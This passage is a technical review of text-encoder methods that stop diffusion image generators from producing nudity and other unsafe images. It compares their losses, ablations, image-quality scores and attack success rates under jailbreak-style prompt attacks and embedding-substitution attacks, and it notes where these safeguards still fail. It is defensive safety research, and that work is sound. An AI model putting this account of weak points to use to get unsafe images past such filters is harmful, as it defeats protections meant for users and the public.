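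Zhao and colleagues give the training time as five minutes in one place and 45 seconds in another. On held-out sexual prompts from I2P, Buster on Stable Diffusion v1.4 removed 92.1% of unsafe images when measured with NudeNet and 95.4% with Q16. For the other six I2P categories, removal ranged from 91.2% to 100%. CLIPScore on COCO captions fell from 24.65 to 24.13, and FID rose from 17.04 to 17.86.

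The perfect score on 4chan prompts is less impressive than it looks because NudeNet's result seems to depend on about seven images. Nearly all the rates for rival methods on this set are multiples of one seventh, such as 28.6% and 42.9%, and the original model's nudity rate is 7%. NSFW-363, which was not used in training, was a harder test. Removal rates there ranged from 78.8% for illegal activity to 97.0% for harassment. Each category has only 33 prompts, so one prompt can shift a rate by three points or more.

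The redirection is also less complete than the loss suggests. A prompt about undressed strangers reading in a library produced a cat in a library, and one about three naked people running produced three cats running along a road. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that Buster understands the prompts well, but it also means that part of the original request still reaches the denoiser. The average cosine similarity between the new embedding and the cat target was 0.76 on the sexual prompts and 0.94 on the 4chan prompts, so the encoder evidently does not map every unsafe prompt to a single point.

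Redirection worked about as well when the target was a dog, a bird or a car instead of a cat, so an operator can choose a different target for each kind of harm. The team trained encoders with a different target object for each I2P category, so that the object in the picture shows which category the prompt fell into. This is a crude form of attribution that needs no token scores or sparse features.

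The Embedding Sanitizer had almost no effect on SDXL, probably because that model has a second CLIP encoder. Buster retrained only the first encoder and still removed 88.7% of nudity on sexual prompts. Buster's strong pull towards an unrelated picture may compete with the second encoder's output better than the Sanitizer's subtraction does.

### A distant target with nudity subtracted

Distorting Embedding Space, or DES, assigns each unsafe prompt a different distant target, then moves that target further from nudity. Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, assume that the further an unsafe embedding moves, the harder it will be for an adversarial prompt to recover the unsafe meaning. They use 6,911 safe and 6,911 unsafe prompts from the sexual category of the published CoPro dataset.

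**Choosing the target.** For each unsafe vector u, DES searches all the safe vectors for the one with the lowest cosine similarity:

s* = argmin_s cos(u, s)

This is the reverse of SafeR-CLIP's rule. Ahn and Jung then found that even these safe vectors still had a positive cosine with n, the embedding of the word "nudity". They therefore subtract the nudity direction:

t = s* − α · n / ‖n‖

Dividing by ‖n‖ gives the direction a length of 1, so α alone sets the size of the step. Suppose the chosen safe vector is (3, 4), the unit nudity direction is (1, 0) and α is 5. The target is then (3, 4) − 5 × (1, 0) = (−2, 4), which leaves the second coordinate unchanged. The safe vector has a length of 5, so its cosine with the nudity direction is 3/5 = 0.6. The target has a length of √20 ≈ 4.47, so its cosine is −2/4.47 ≈ −0.45, which means it points partly away from nudity. Real embeddings are much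 longer vectors, and the default α for them is 200.

Training combines three losses. In their formulas, a prime marks a vector from the encoder being trained, and unprimed vectors come from the original encoder.

The unsafe loss pulls each unsafe prompt towards its target:

L_unsafe = 1 − cos(u′, t)

The safe loss keeps harmless prompts near their original embeddings:

L_safe = [1 − cos(s′, s)] + [1 − cos(s′ + α · n / ‖n‖, s)]

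Its first bracket is the usual preservation term. The second adds the nudity direction to the safe vector before comparing it with the original. With α = 5 again, the vector (0, 5) is perpendicular to the nudity direction, and adding (5, 0) turns it by 45 degrees, for a penalty of 0.29. The vector (3, 4) already points partly towards nudity, so the same addition turns it less and the penalty is 0.11. Ahn and Jung designed this to keep the vectors of clearly harmless prompts close to the originals and to let those of ambiguous prompts change more. The second bracket also pushes harmless prompts away from nudity, because it is smallest when the encoder has already subtracted the nudity direction from s′.

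The neutralisation loss acts on the word itself:

L_neutral = 1 − cos(n′, e₀)

where e₀ is the embedding of an empty prompt. Some attacks work by extracting a vector for nudity from the encoder, and this loss is meant to leave them with nothing useful to extract. The full objective is

L = λ · L_safe + (1 − λ) · (L_unsafe + L_neutral)

with λ = 0.3. Training the encoder for Stable Diffusion v1.5 takes two epochs of 45 seconds each on an A100 graphics card, or 90 seconds in total.

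Without the safe loss, the model could no longer follow ordinary prompts. Training with the unsafe loss alone gave an average ASR of 0.35% on adversarial prompts, but CLIPScore fell to 9.63 and FID rose to 106.34. Adding the safe loss restored CLIPScore to 25.07, with an ASR of 1.01%. Adding the neutralisation loss as well raised CLIPScore to 25.52 and lowered the ASR to 0.52%. As with the Embedding Sanitizer, the balance between blocking unsafe prompts and following ordinary ones is delicate. With λ = 0.6, CLIPScore was almost the same as the original model's, but the ASR rose to 9.70%.

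The most useful ablation for the choice of target compares near and far targets within the same method, on Stable Diffusion v1.5.

| Target for unsafe prompts | Average ASR | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest safe vector | 54.13% | 26.32 |
| Random safe vector | 44.39% | 25.82 |
| Farthest safe vector | 38.50% | 25.75 |
| Farthest, minus nudity (α = 50) | 20.74% | 25.97 |
| Farthest, minus nudity (α = 100) | 9.10% | 26.00 |
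| Farthest, minus nudity (α = 200) | 0.52% | 25.52 |

Moving the target farther away helps, as Ahn and Jung assumed, but more than a third of the attacks still succeed. Subtracting the nudity direction as well stops nearly all of the rest. This fits the SafeText experiment, in which the direction of an embedding mattered much more for harm than its length. SafeR-CLIP's nearby targets worked well on the ordinary prompts in I2P, but they may be too weak for adversarial ones.

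**Results on Stable Diffusion v1.5.** Ahn and Jung tested Safe-CLIP alongside DES. The rows for adversarial prompts give the ASR as judged by NudeNet.

| Test | Original | Safe-CLIP | DES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts detected on I2P | 851 | 404 | 16 |
| SneakyPrompt | 45.16% | 12.10% | 0.00% |
| MMA | 73.93% | 21.21% | 0.40% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.13% | 65.42% | 0.93% |
| P4D | 94.93% | 50.37% | 0.74% |
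| Average of these four | 78.04% | 37.28% | 0.52% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk (white-box) | 95.78% | 77.46% | 18.31% |
| FID on COCO | 16.57 | 17.49 | 15.44 |
| CLIPScore on COCO | 26.46 | 25.73 | 25.52 |

Detections fell from 851 to 16, an erasure rate of 98.1%. The drop was also steep for female breasts and genitals alone, from 260 detections to one. The other 15 detections left were of feet, bellies and armpits. Ahn and Jung examined the images from adversarial prompts that still succeeded and judged nearly all of them to be false alarms by the detector.

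The comparison with Safe-CLIP is somewhat uneven, because Safe-CLIP covers twenty kinds of harm and this version of DES covers only one. A broader version of DES adds 8,931 prompt pairs about violence and illegal activity and replaces "nudity" in the neutralisation loss with "nudity, blood, politics". On the six other I2P categories, the share of images that Q16 flagged fell from 30.06% to 1.88%. However, CLIPScore and FID worsened to 24.90 and 19.10.

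DES trains the text encoder only on readable sentences, yet it also stopped adversarial prompts that often look like nonsense. Ahn and Jung attribute this to where those prompts lie in the embedding space. Before training, their embeddings had a positive cosine similarity with "nudity", much like those of ordinary unsafe sentences, and after training the similarity was negative. A change that moves the readable prompts therefore also moves most of the adversarial ones.

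The retrained encoder does not redirect every unsafe prompt. In the white-box test, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against DES in 18.31% of cases. The unchanged denoiser can still draw nudity, and retraining the encoder only makes it harder for a prompt to produce an embedding that leads to it. AdvUnlearn, which trains the encoder against an adversary, did about as well on this test, at 19.72%. DES also lowers the attack success rate on the newer FLUX.1, though less completely than on Stable Diffusion v1.5.

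### Images unrelated to the request

A distant target may produce a picture that has nothing to do with what the user asked for. With DES, one adversarial prompt produced a painting of a fox. In the training data, an unsafe sentence about a flirtatious conversation has a target about zebras at sunset, and at least two other unsafe sentences have the same target. This works much like a refusal for someone who deliberately asks for pornography, but a user who meant no harm gets a strange picture and no explanation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Buster could return a rejection message instead, but that would need a separate step to recognise the redirected embedding, and a user with a copy of the model could delete that step.

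How often this affects innocent users depends on which sentences are labeled unsafe in the training data. CoPro's sexual category includes a sentence about a historical document on the punishment of women for prostitution and another about women marching for their rights under an insulting label, though neither calls for a nude picture. The selection rule gave the first a target about granola bars in a hiker's backpack and the second a target about a craftsman carving wood. The sentences were presumably labeled unsafe because of their offensive words, but training teaches the encoder to discard the rest of their meaning too.

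Retraining can also shift the embeddings of harmless prompts that are close to unsafe ones. For "A shirtless man in a hat making lunch", DES lowered CLIPScore from 30.34 to 22.06, far more than the average drop of about one point on COCO. Smaller losses are harder to see in these scores. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that DES scored 71.6 on TIFA, compared with 76.3 for the unprotected model, even though its FID had improved.

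Redirecting a prompt to a distant target does not always erase the whole request. In an example from Ahn and Jung, DES still generated the actor Tom Holland when an I2P prompt named him, and Buster's image of cats still showed the library. A prompt that differs from the training examples may move only part of the way to its target. This preserves some of the scene, but users can't rely on it, and it may also leave some of the harmful content.

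The usual scores don't help much in weighing relevance against safety. When Buster lowered CLIPScore on sexual prompts from 22.50 to 16.43, Zhao and colleagues counted this as a success because the images no longer matched the unsafe requests. By this measure, a clothed version of the requested scene would probably look worse than an unrelated picture of a cat, although many users would prefer it. The retrieval tests for Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP come closer to measuring how much of the prompt's meaning is preserved, but they test image search with CLIP rather than image generation.

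A compromise might be to take the nearest safe caption, as SafeR-CLIP does, and subtract the nudity direction from it, as DES does. For a caption involving nudity, the target would then keep the people and the setting while pointing away from the nudity. Ahn and Jung's ablation applied the subtraction only to the farthest safe vectors, so it doesn't show how far the target needs to be from the unsafe caption once the nudity direction is removed.

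## Training the text encoder against an adversary

Safe-CLIP, SafeText, Buster and DES all train on a fixed collection of unsafe prompts. An encoder can perform well on those prompts while other inputs still produce the same content. Adversarial training adds an adversary that learns to find what remains of a concept while the encoder learns to hide it. The encoder then trains on whatever the adversary finds.

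The adversary can work on the text encoder's input or its output. In AdvUnlearn, it searches for inputs that still make the model generate the concept. In TEA, it is a small classifier that detects traces of the concept in the encoder's output. Training against the classifier takes far less compute because it never runs the denoiser.

### AdvUnlearn

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, introduced AdvUnlearn, the first method to train a text encoder against an opponent of this kind. It nests one optimisation problem inside another:

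minimise over θ: ℓ_u(θ, c\*), where c\* = argmin_c ℓ_atk(θ, c)

Here θ stands for the weights being trained and c for an input close to the name of the concept. The inner loss ℓ_atk is small when the current model, given c, predicts nearly the same noise as the original model predicts for the concept. A small loss means that c still produces the concept. The outer step changes the weights so that c\* no longer produces the concept, and the inner and outer steps alternate for 1,000 rounds.

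The outer loss has an erasure term and a retention term:

ℓ_u = ‖ε_θ(z, c\*) − [ε₀(z) − η(ε₀(z, c\*) − ε₀(z))]‖² + γ ‖ε_θ(z, p_r) − ε₀(z, p_r)‖²

Here ε₀ is the original model's noise prediction, ε_θ is the current model's, and p_r is a harmless prompt whose results should stay the same. The erasure term comes from ESD and uses no anchor prompt. Its target, in square brackets, is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. Suppose one number in the noise prediction is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with c\*. With η = 1, the value used in AdvUnlearn, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the model learns to move away from the concept by as much as it used to move towards it. The loss depends on the denoiser's noise prediction, so every update requires backpropagating through the denoiser, even when only the encoder is being trained.

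The results depend heavily on the retention term. Zhang and colleagues took prompts of the form "a photo of" an object, used a language model to remove any that might suggest nudity, and kept 243. Without that filter, the attack success rate (ASR) under the white-box test UnlearnDiffAtk was 38.03% instead of 21.13%, presumably because some of the unfiltered prompts preserved part of what the other term was meant to erase. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 increased CLIPScore from 28.2 to 30.0, but also raised the ASR from 13.18% to 36.63%.

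### Encoder or denoiser?

Zhang and colleagues first applied their method to the U-Net, where ESD normally works, and then to the text encoder. The table shows their results for nudity on Stable Diffusion v1.4, including the attack success rate (ASR) under UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Training | Part trained | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with an opponent | U-Net | 43.48% | 26.48 |
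| AdvUnlearn (opponent and retention) | U-Net | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn (opponent and retention) | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

In the U-Net, adding retention cancelled most of the gain from training against an opponent. In the encoder, AdvUnlearn reached a much lower ASR at about the same image quality, which is the main evidence for training the encoder. The table gives weaker evidence that the opponent itself helps. ESD alone brought the encoder's ASR down to 3.52%, though with very poor images, and no run trained the encoder with retention but without an opponent. The closest comparison is a version that used less compute because the opponent took one optimisation step per round instead of 30. Its ASR was higher, at 28.87%, so a stronger opponent does seem to help.

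For nudity, the ASR fell as more of the encoder's layers were trained. Training only the first few layers was not enough, although the first layer was sufficient for objects and artistic styles. This is consistent with the doubts about applying Basu and colleagues' tracing results to unsafe content.

An encoder trained on v1.4 can also replace the encoder in related models without further training. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, it lowered the ASR from 95.74% to 16.20%. It did less well in two customised models, DreamShaper (90.14% to 61.27%) and Protogen (83.10% to 42.96%). Customisation has probably changed their denoisers, so an embedding that is harmless in v1.4 may be less so in them.

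### How later work overtook it

AdvUnlearn is slow, taking about 22 hours on a single graphics card for 1,000 rounds of 79 seconds each. It also reduces quality more than its FID suggests. In tests by Yousaf and colleagues, it scored 63.1 on TIFA, compared with 76.3 for the unprotected model.

The more serious problem is that AdvUnlearn often fails on inputs that the opponent did not cover. It still stops nearly all adversarial text prompts, but not tests that supply a new embedding in place of ordinary words. Zhang and colleagues themselves measured an ASR of 39.44% on such a test. *BARRIER* (2026) reports 66.31%, compared with 4.21% for STEREO, which trains the denoiser against an opponent. *VisualErase* reports 49.3% for AdvUnlearn, and 44.9% on a further test that uses no text. The unprotected model scores 42.4% on the test without text, so training the encoder gave no protection there,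 as expected with the denoiser unchanged. STEREO scored 47.5% on the same test, so training the denoiser does not fully solve the problem either. Both kinds of input matter mainly for models that people can download.

In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue that AdvUnlearn's adversary was weaker than it needed to be. The adversary's loss is an average over random noise and noise levels, which AdvUnlearn estimates from one random draw per step. As a result, the adversary tends to find inputs that match the concept only loosely, and the encoder trains on poor examples. Their method, S-GRACE, adds a term to the adversary's loss that rewards similarity to the concept as the original encoder represents it. Adding this term reduced the ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk from 73.94% to 12.68%. With five times the weight on the term, the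 ASR was 37.32%, so the weight needs careful tuning.

S-GRACE also measures erasure on the embeddings instead of on the noise prediction, so updating the encoder doesn't require running the denoiser, and removing a concept takes four minutes. On v1.4, its average ASR for nudity across ordinary prompts and three adversarial tests was 8.80%, compared with 16.38% for AdvUnlearn, at about the same CLIPScore. Other harms were much harder to remove, with an average ASR of 22.52% for violence and 50.68% for illegal activity. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to the test with new embeddings.

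The case for training the encoder instead of the denoiser has also weakened. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to the denoiser but chooses the erasure target by optimisation, moving it towards the centre of a group of related terms such as "naked" and "erotic". Adding this target to AdvUnlearn lowered the ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk from 64.79% to 5.63%. Zhang and colleagues reported the 64.79% figure for the U-Net, so much of the U-Net's poor result in 2024 seems to have come from the target rather than the choice of network.

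### TEA: a classifier as the opponent

TEA, by Farashah and colleagues, trains on pairs of prompts instead of searching for inputs. Each pair has a concept prompt, such as "topless woman in garden", and an anchor prompt, such as "woman in floral summer dress in garden". For nudity, a language model wrote 50 concept prompts and five anchors for each, giving 250 pairs.

The opponent is a discriminator, a network with two layers that receives the encoder's vector for one token and estimates the probability D that the token comes from a concept prompt. Its loss is

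L_D = −mean log D(h_c) − mean log(1 − D(h_a))

where h_c is a token vector from a concept prompt and h_a is one from an anchor prompt. The loss is small when D is near 1 for concept tokens and near 0 for anchor tokens. The encoder has the opposite aim for concept tokens, together with a preservation loss that holds the anchors in place:

L_adv = −mean log(1 − D(h_c))

L_pres = mean [1 − cos(h_a, h_a⁰)]

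L_enc = 0.5 · L_adv + 1.0 · L_pres

Here h_a⁰ is the original encoder's vector for the same anchor token. If the discriminator assigns a 90% probability that a token comes from a concept prompt, that token adds −log 0.1, or about 2.30, to L_adv. At D = 0.5, when the discriminator does no better than chance, the token adds 0.69. Each training round updates the discriminator once and then the encoder once.

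Unlike DES and SafeR-CLIP, this method has no loss that pulls a concept prompt towards a particular target. The anchors serve only as the discriminator's examples of safe prompts, and the encoder can move a concept prompt anywhere on the safe side of the boundary. To check this, Farashah and colleagues rewrote the anchors to leave out the nudity without naming any clothing. The average ASR on adversarial prompts rose only from 1.14% to 2.50%, and CLIPScore stayed the same. They suspect the increase came from anchors such as "a woman taking a bath", which still suggest nudity.

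The current encoder also recomputes the anchors' vectors at every step. When the team instead fixed these vectors at the original encoder's values, the discriminator soon became so accurate that it gave the encoder little useful guidance.

The discriminator checks every token except padding. This includes words that appear in both prompts, such as "garden", because in the concept prompt the vector for "garden" already contains some of the meaning of "topless". Aligning only the words that carry the concept, labelled by hand, raised the ASR on the MMA prompts from 1.20% to 28.30% and the average over three sets to 11.76%, while CLIPScore improved slightly from 30.65 to 30.88. This is some of the clearest evidence that a repair has to reach the words around the offending one. TEA does not directly align padding, which also carries meaning in v1.4. However, the same weights produce the padding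 vectors, and the low success rates suggest that these vectors change along with the rest.

### A bound on the remaining risk

TEA includes a mathematical argument that links the discriminator's failure to the safety of the images. Let h(z) be the probability that the frozen generator draws the concept given the embedding z. The risk on concept prompts, R_c, is the average of h over their embeddings, and the risk on anchor prompts, R_a, is the average of h over theirs. Because the generator does not change, h is the same function in both cases and only the embeddings differ.

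The argument measures that difference with a quantity called the H-divergence:

d_H = 2 · max over η in H of | Pr_c[η(z) = 1] − Pr_a[η(z) = 1] |

H is a set of classifiers, and each classifier η flags some embeddings and passes others. Half of d_H is therefore the largest gap that any classifier in the set can achieve between the share of concept embeddings it flags and the share of anchor embeddings it flags. (Strictly, the formula uses the least upper bound, in case no single classifier attains the maximum.)

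Now take the classifier that flags z whenever h(z) is above some threshold t. If H contains this classifier, its gap cannot be larger than half of d_H:

Pr_c[h(z) > t] − Pr_a[h(z) > t] ≤ ½ d_H

This holds for every t from 0 to 1. The average of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve of Pr[h(z) > t] as t runs from 0 to 1. Adding up the inequality over all thresholds therefore turns the left side into R_c − R_a and leaves the right side as it is, which gives

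R_c ≤ R_a + ½ d_H

Suppose anchor prompts produce nudity 1% of the time, and the best classifier flags 55% of concept embeddings and 45% of anchor embeddings. That 10-point advantage gives a d_H of 0.2, so the risk on concept prompts is at most 1% + 10% = 11%. If a classifier could separate the two groups perfectly, the cap would be an uninformative 101%.

TEA's training loss has one part for each term. The preservation loss should keep R_a low, and the adversarial loss should reduce d_H. Farashah and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium at which the two groups of embeddings have identical distributions and d_H is zero. The proof assumes a discriminator that can represent any function and an encoder flexible enough to make the groups match without harming the anchors. It does not show that a short training run will reach this equilibrium.

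### What the bound guarantees

The bound limits an average over a distribution of concept prompts. In the example, a risk of 11% could mean that every prompt produces nudity about one time in nine, or that 11% of the prompts produce it every time and the others never do. An adversary would look for prompts that produce it every time. An adversarial prompt may also be so unlike the concept prompts that the distribution hardly includes it, and then the bound does not apply to it. Even for ordinary prompts, 50 sentences from a language model are a small sample of the ways people ask for nudity.

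The bound also requires the best classifier in H, which training only approximates. For the proof to hold, H must contain classifiers that can estimate from an embedding how likely the denoiser is to draw the concept. TEA's discriminator processes one token at a time, so it can miss harm that comes from a combination of tokens. For example, suppose concept prompts contain the vector pairs AA or BB, and anchor prompts contain AB or BA, all equally often. A classifier given only one vector at a time does no better than chance, while one given both can classify every prompt correctly.

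Even a discriminator of the right kind can miss information that the encoder still reveals. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder for tweets to predict sentiment while hiding the author's race from a discriminator. At the end of training, the discriminator was right 49.0% of the time, no better than chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same data, and it reached 56.0%. In a second task, the discriminator was right about 54% of the time and the new classifier 63.1%. The data had equal numbers in each group, so the new classifiers had advantages of about 12 and 26 points. With an anchor risk of 1%, the caps based on the new classifiers would be 13% and 27%, compared with about 1% and 9% based on the original discriminators. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization,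 Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) likewise recovered supposedly hidden attributes with a simple logistic regression.

Farashah and colleagues ran such a check by averaging each prompt's token vectors at every layer of the encoder and training a new linear classifier to separate concept prompts from anchors. The two groups were easy to separate at all layers of the original encoder. TEA made them harder to separate at every transformer layer, especially the last ones, and had a larger effect than DES. Concept prompts remained almost perfectly separable from unrelated COCO captions, so the encoder had not made all prompts look alike. This is good evidence that the alignment works as intended, but a linear classifier on averaged vectors can only underestimate d_H. A larger network that sees all the tokens might still separate concept prompts from anchors.

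The bound is therefore better understood as a reason for the design than as a guarantee of safety, so evidence that TEA withstands adversarial prompts has to come from tests.

### TEA on Stable Diffusion v1.4

On three published sets of adversarial prompts, TEA did about as well as the best earlier encoder methods and trained much faster.

| Method | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average ASR | CLIPScore | Training time |
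|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected v1.4 | 93.20% | 98.13% | 86.40% | 92.58% | 31.45 | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.10% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 1.38% | 29.17 | 15 hours |
| DES | 1.50% | 0.93% | 1.10% | 1.18% | 30.48 | 90 seconds |
| TEA | 1.20% | 0.00% | 2.21% | 1.14% | 30.72 | 5 seconds |

The differences in average ASR are too small to rank the three methods. Their FID scores are also close, ranging from 13.96 to 14.37. TEA's advantages are a slightly better CLIPScore than DES and a short training run of two passes through 250 pairs, or about 16 updates at the stated batch size. TEA also lowers the ASR on Stable Diffusion 3.5, though less completely.

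DES matches this robustness without an adversary, so it is unclear how much adversarial training contributes. A direct test would train on the same 250 pairs but simply pull each concept prompt towards its anchor. Farashah and colleagues did not include this test, so some of TEA's success may come from well-matched pairs rather than the discriminator.

TEA seems less sensitive to its settings than some of the methods that balance similar losses. The average ASR stayed below 2% in five of the six combinations tested for the two weights in L_enc. In the sixth, which weighted preservation four times as heavily as the adversarial loss, the ASR rose to 4.96%, with a CLIPScore of 30.97.

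NudeNet made eight detections in the 4,703 images generated with TEA from the real user prompts in I2P, an erasure rate above 99%. Detections of male nudity fell about as much as those of female nudity, although most of the training prompts describe women, so the encoder evidently learned something more general than the specific prompts it was trained on.

Side effects are easier to measure when the erased concepts are celebrities, because a face recogniser can be used to check for both the erased people and others. After TEA erased ten celebrities at once, the recogniser identified them in fewer than 1% of images. It still identified 100 other celebrities in 82.6% of their images, compared with 89.8% for the original model. At least 96.8% of the images of erased celebrities still contained a face. After AdvUnlearn erased a single person, only 70.8% did, so part of its apparent success came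 from generating images without a face.

In white-box tests for nudity, TEA had the lowest ASR of the methods compared under UnlearnDiffAtk, MMA and Ring-A-Bell. All three attacks work through the prompt. Farashah and colleagues don't report testing TEA against attacks that use new embeddings, which recovered nudity from AdvUnlearn in 39% to 66% of cases. Like AdvUnlearn, TEA leaves the denoiser able to draw nudity, so it may well have the same weakness. They also tested only nudity, and the results for S-GRACE suggest that violence and illegal activity would be considerably harder to remove.

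## What encoder alignment costs on harmless prompts

The newest encoder methods hardly worsen the usual scores on harmless prompts. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, DES has a better FID than the unprotected model (16.23 against 17.23), and its CLIPScore is only one point lower (25.5 against 26.5). Ahn and Jung describe its scores as comparable to the original model's. Yousaf and colleagues, several of whom had earlier developed SafeR-CLIP, call this an illusion, because neither score measures whether the image contains what the prompt describes. Every encoder method they compared lost points on TIFA, which does measure this. Safe-CLIP lost the most, falling from 76.3 to 60.1.

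### What FID and CLIPScore miss

FID compares two collections of images without using the prompts, so it can't show whether each image matches its prompt. Suppose a model draws two red vases when asked for three blue ones, and three blue vases when asked for two red ones. Swapping the images would correct both mistakes but leave the FID unchanged, because the collection would be the same. FID is also an uncertain guide to general image quality. The *SDXL* report (2023) gives SDXL the worst FID of the three Stable Diffusion versions it compares, and recommends human judges instead.

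CLIPScore does use the prompt, but CLIP is poor at counting, so a picture with the wrong number of vases can still score well. In some of Yousaf and colleagues' examples, the wrong picture scores higher than the right one.

Most safety papers rely on FID and CLIPScore. Yousaf and colleagues reviewed the evaluations of twelve methods, of which eleven reported FID and eleven reported CLIPScore. SPQR, a more recent benchmark by Alam and colleagues, also uses CLIPScore for prompt adherence and FID for quality. The SAFREE paper was unusual in reporting TIFA.

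### How TIFA and GenEval score an image

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses questions to score how well an image matches its prompt. A language model splits the prompt into elements and writes two questions about each. For "A photo of three dogs", the elements are "photo", "three" and "dogs", and the questions about "three" are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?". A second language model answers the questions from the text alone, and TIFA drops any question on which the two models' answers differ. A vision-language model then answers the remaining questions from the image. The score is the share of its answers that match those expected from the prompt.

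If all six questions about the dogs are kept and the image shows only two dogs, the image fails both counting questions and scores 4/6, or 0.67. The full benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. On 800 images that people rated for faithfulness to the prompt, TIFA's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore.

The model that answers the questions also makes mistakes. The one Hu and colleagues recommended matched human answers 84.5% of the time. Yousaf and colleagues replaced it with a newer model, Qwen3, so their scores can be compared with each other but not with those in the SAFREE paper.

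*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses an object detector instead of questions. The detector finds and counts the objects and compares their positions. CLIP then classifies each object's colour with the background removed. An image passes only if every element is right. On counting, GenEval agreed with human judges 22 percentage points more often than CLIPScore did.

The detector agrees less with human scores on recent generators. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that it scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 17.7 points lower than people did. The gap was only about three points for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, so the detector is probably still adequate for v1.4.

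### The hidden loss

The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion v1.4. The average ASR, measured with NudeNet, covers the sexual prompts in I2P and four adversarial sets (MMA, SneakyPrompt, Ring-A-Bell and P4D). The GenEval score leaves out two of the six tasks, relative position and giving two objects different colours, because the unprotected model nearly always fails them.

| Method | Part changed | TIFA | GenEval | Average ASR | FID | CLIPScore |
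|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected v1.4 | – | 76.3 | 60.8 | 67.6% | 17.23 | 26.5 |
| DES | Encoder | 71.6 | 56.7 | 1.0% | 16.23 | 25.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | Encoder | 63.1 | 54.2 | 0.4% | 20.67 | 23.9 |
| Safe-CLIP | Encoder | 60.1 | 39.1 | 38.1% | 33.40 | 22.3 |
| SafeR-CLIP | Encoder | 60.7 | 39.5 | 35.1% | 32.31 | 22.4 |
| SAGE | Encoder | 75.4 | 59.8 | 1.2% | 15.93 | 26.4 |
| RECE | Denoiser | 74.8 | 56.2 | 18.1% | 17.51 | 26.0 |
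| STEREO | Denoiser | 69.9 | 46.7 | 2.5% | 21.69 | 24.6 |
| MACE | Denoiser | 62.6 | 36.2 | 7.4% | 24.87 | 23.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | Guidance | 73.9 | 58.4 | 59.8% | 21.85 | 25.5 |

Each TIFA prompt has about six questions, so DES's loss of 4.7 points means roughly three more wrong answers for every ten prompts, and AdvUnlearn's loss means about eight. The losses vary by category. DES fell from 84.1 to 71.1 on food but only from 52.9 to 51.7 on spatial relations, while AdvUnlearn fell from 63.6 to 44.5 on counting. DES's 13-point drop on food is unlikely to be due to chance because that category has 911 questions. Shape has only 69, and RECE's apparent gain there, from 58.0 to 66.7, comes from six questions.

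"Illusion" fits DES better than the other encoder methods, because AdvUnlearn, Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP also have clearly worse FID and CLIPScores. CLIPScore ranks the nine protected models in the same order as TIFA, except that DES and Safe Latent Diffusion tie. Its main weakness in this comparison is its scale, on which a one-point drop looks negligible. CLIPScore is much less useful for finding out what went wrong, since DES's images scored about 0.30 (before multiplying by 100) in every TIFA category, including food.

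The Safe-CLIP row warrants some caution because Ahn and Jung reported far better FID and CLIPScore for Safe-CLIP on v1.5 than the figures here. Yousaf and colleagues used the training settings from their SafeR-CLIP paper, so the score of 60.1 is probably for a retrained version. SafeR-CLIP's closer targets, which Yousaf and colleagues introduced to avoid disrupting the embedding space, raised TIFA by only 0.6 points over this version.

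TEA, Buster and SafeText are missing from the table. In tests by Farashah and colleagues, TEA lowered CLIPScore nearly as much as DES did, so it may well do similar hidden damage on harmless prompts.

An independent test supports the result for AdvUnlearn. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 nudity-removal methods, most of which change the denoiser, on v1.4. AdvUnlearn lowered the model's GenEval score by 10.2%, close to the 10.9% in the table above. On T2I-CompBench++, a broader test of attributes, numbers and spatial relations, it lowered the score by 36.6%, while FID rose only from 17.87 to 18.48.

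Their most worrying result is for harmless prompts close to the erased concept. They took 200 nudity-related I2P prompts and had ChatGPT rewrite them without the nudity, so that "a naked man" became "a man". On these prompts, AdvUnlearn's text-matching score fell by 64.5%. It may therefore follow ordinary requests for pictures of people much less well than the averages suggest.

Scores also fall on long prompts. Yousaf and colleagues tested 100 harmless prompts averaging 66 words, with GPT-4o as the judge. The unprotected model scored 56.1, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. DES therefore scored about a fifth lower than the unprotected model, compared with 6% lower on TIFA's much shorter prompts.

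### Crowded embeddings

Most encoder methods protect harmless prompts individually by keeping each prompt's new embedding close to its old one. Yousaf and colleagues argue that this does not protect the relations between prompts, which they measure in two ways.

Embedding spread is the average squared distance of a set of embeddings from their mean:

S = (1/B) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

Here zᵢ is the embedding of harmless prompt i, scaled to length 1, z̄ is the mean of all the embeddings, and B is the number of prompts. The spread ratio is the retrained encoder's spread divided by the original's. A ratio below 1 means the prompt embeddings have moved closer together.

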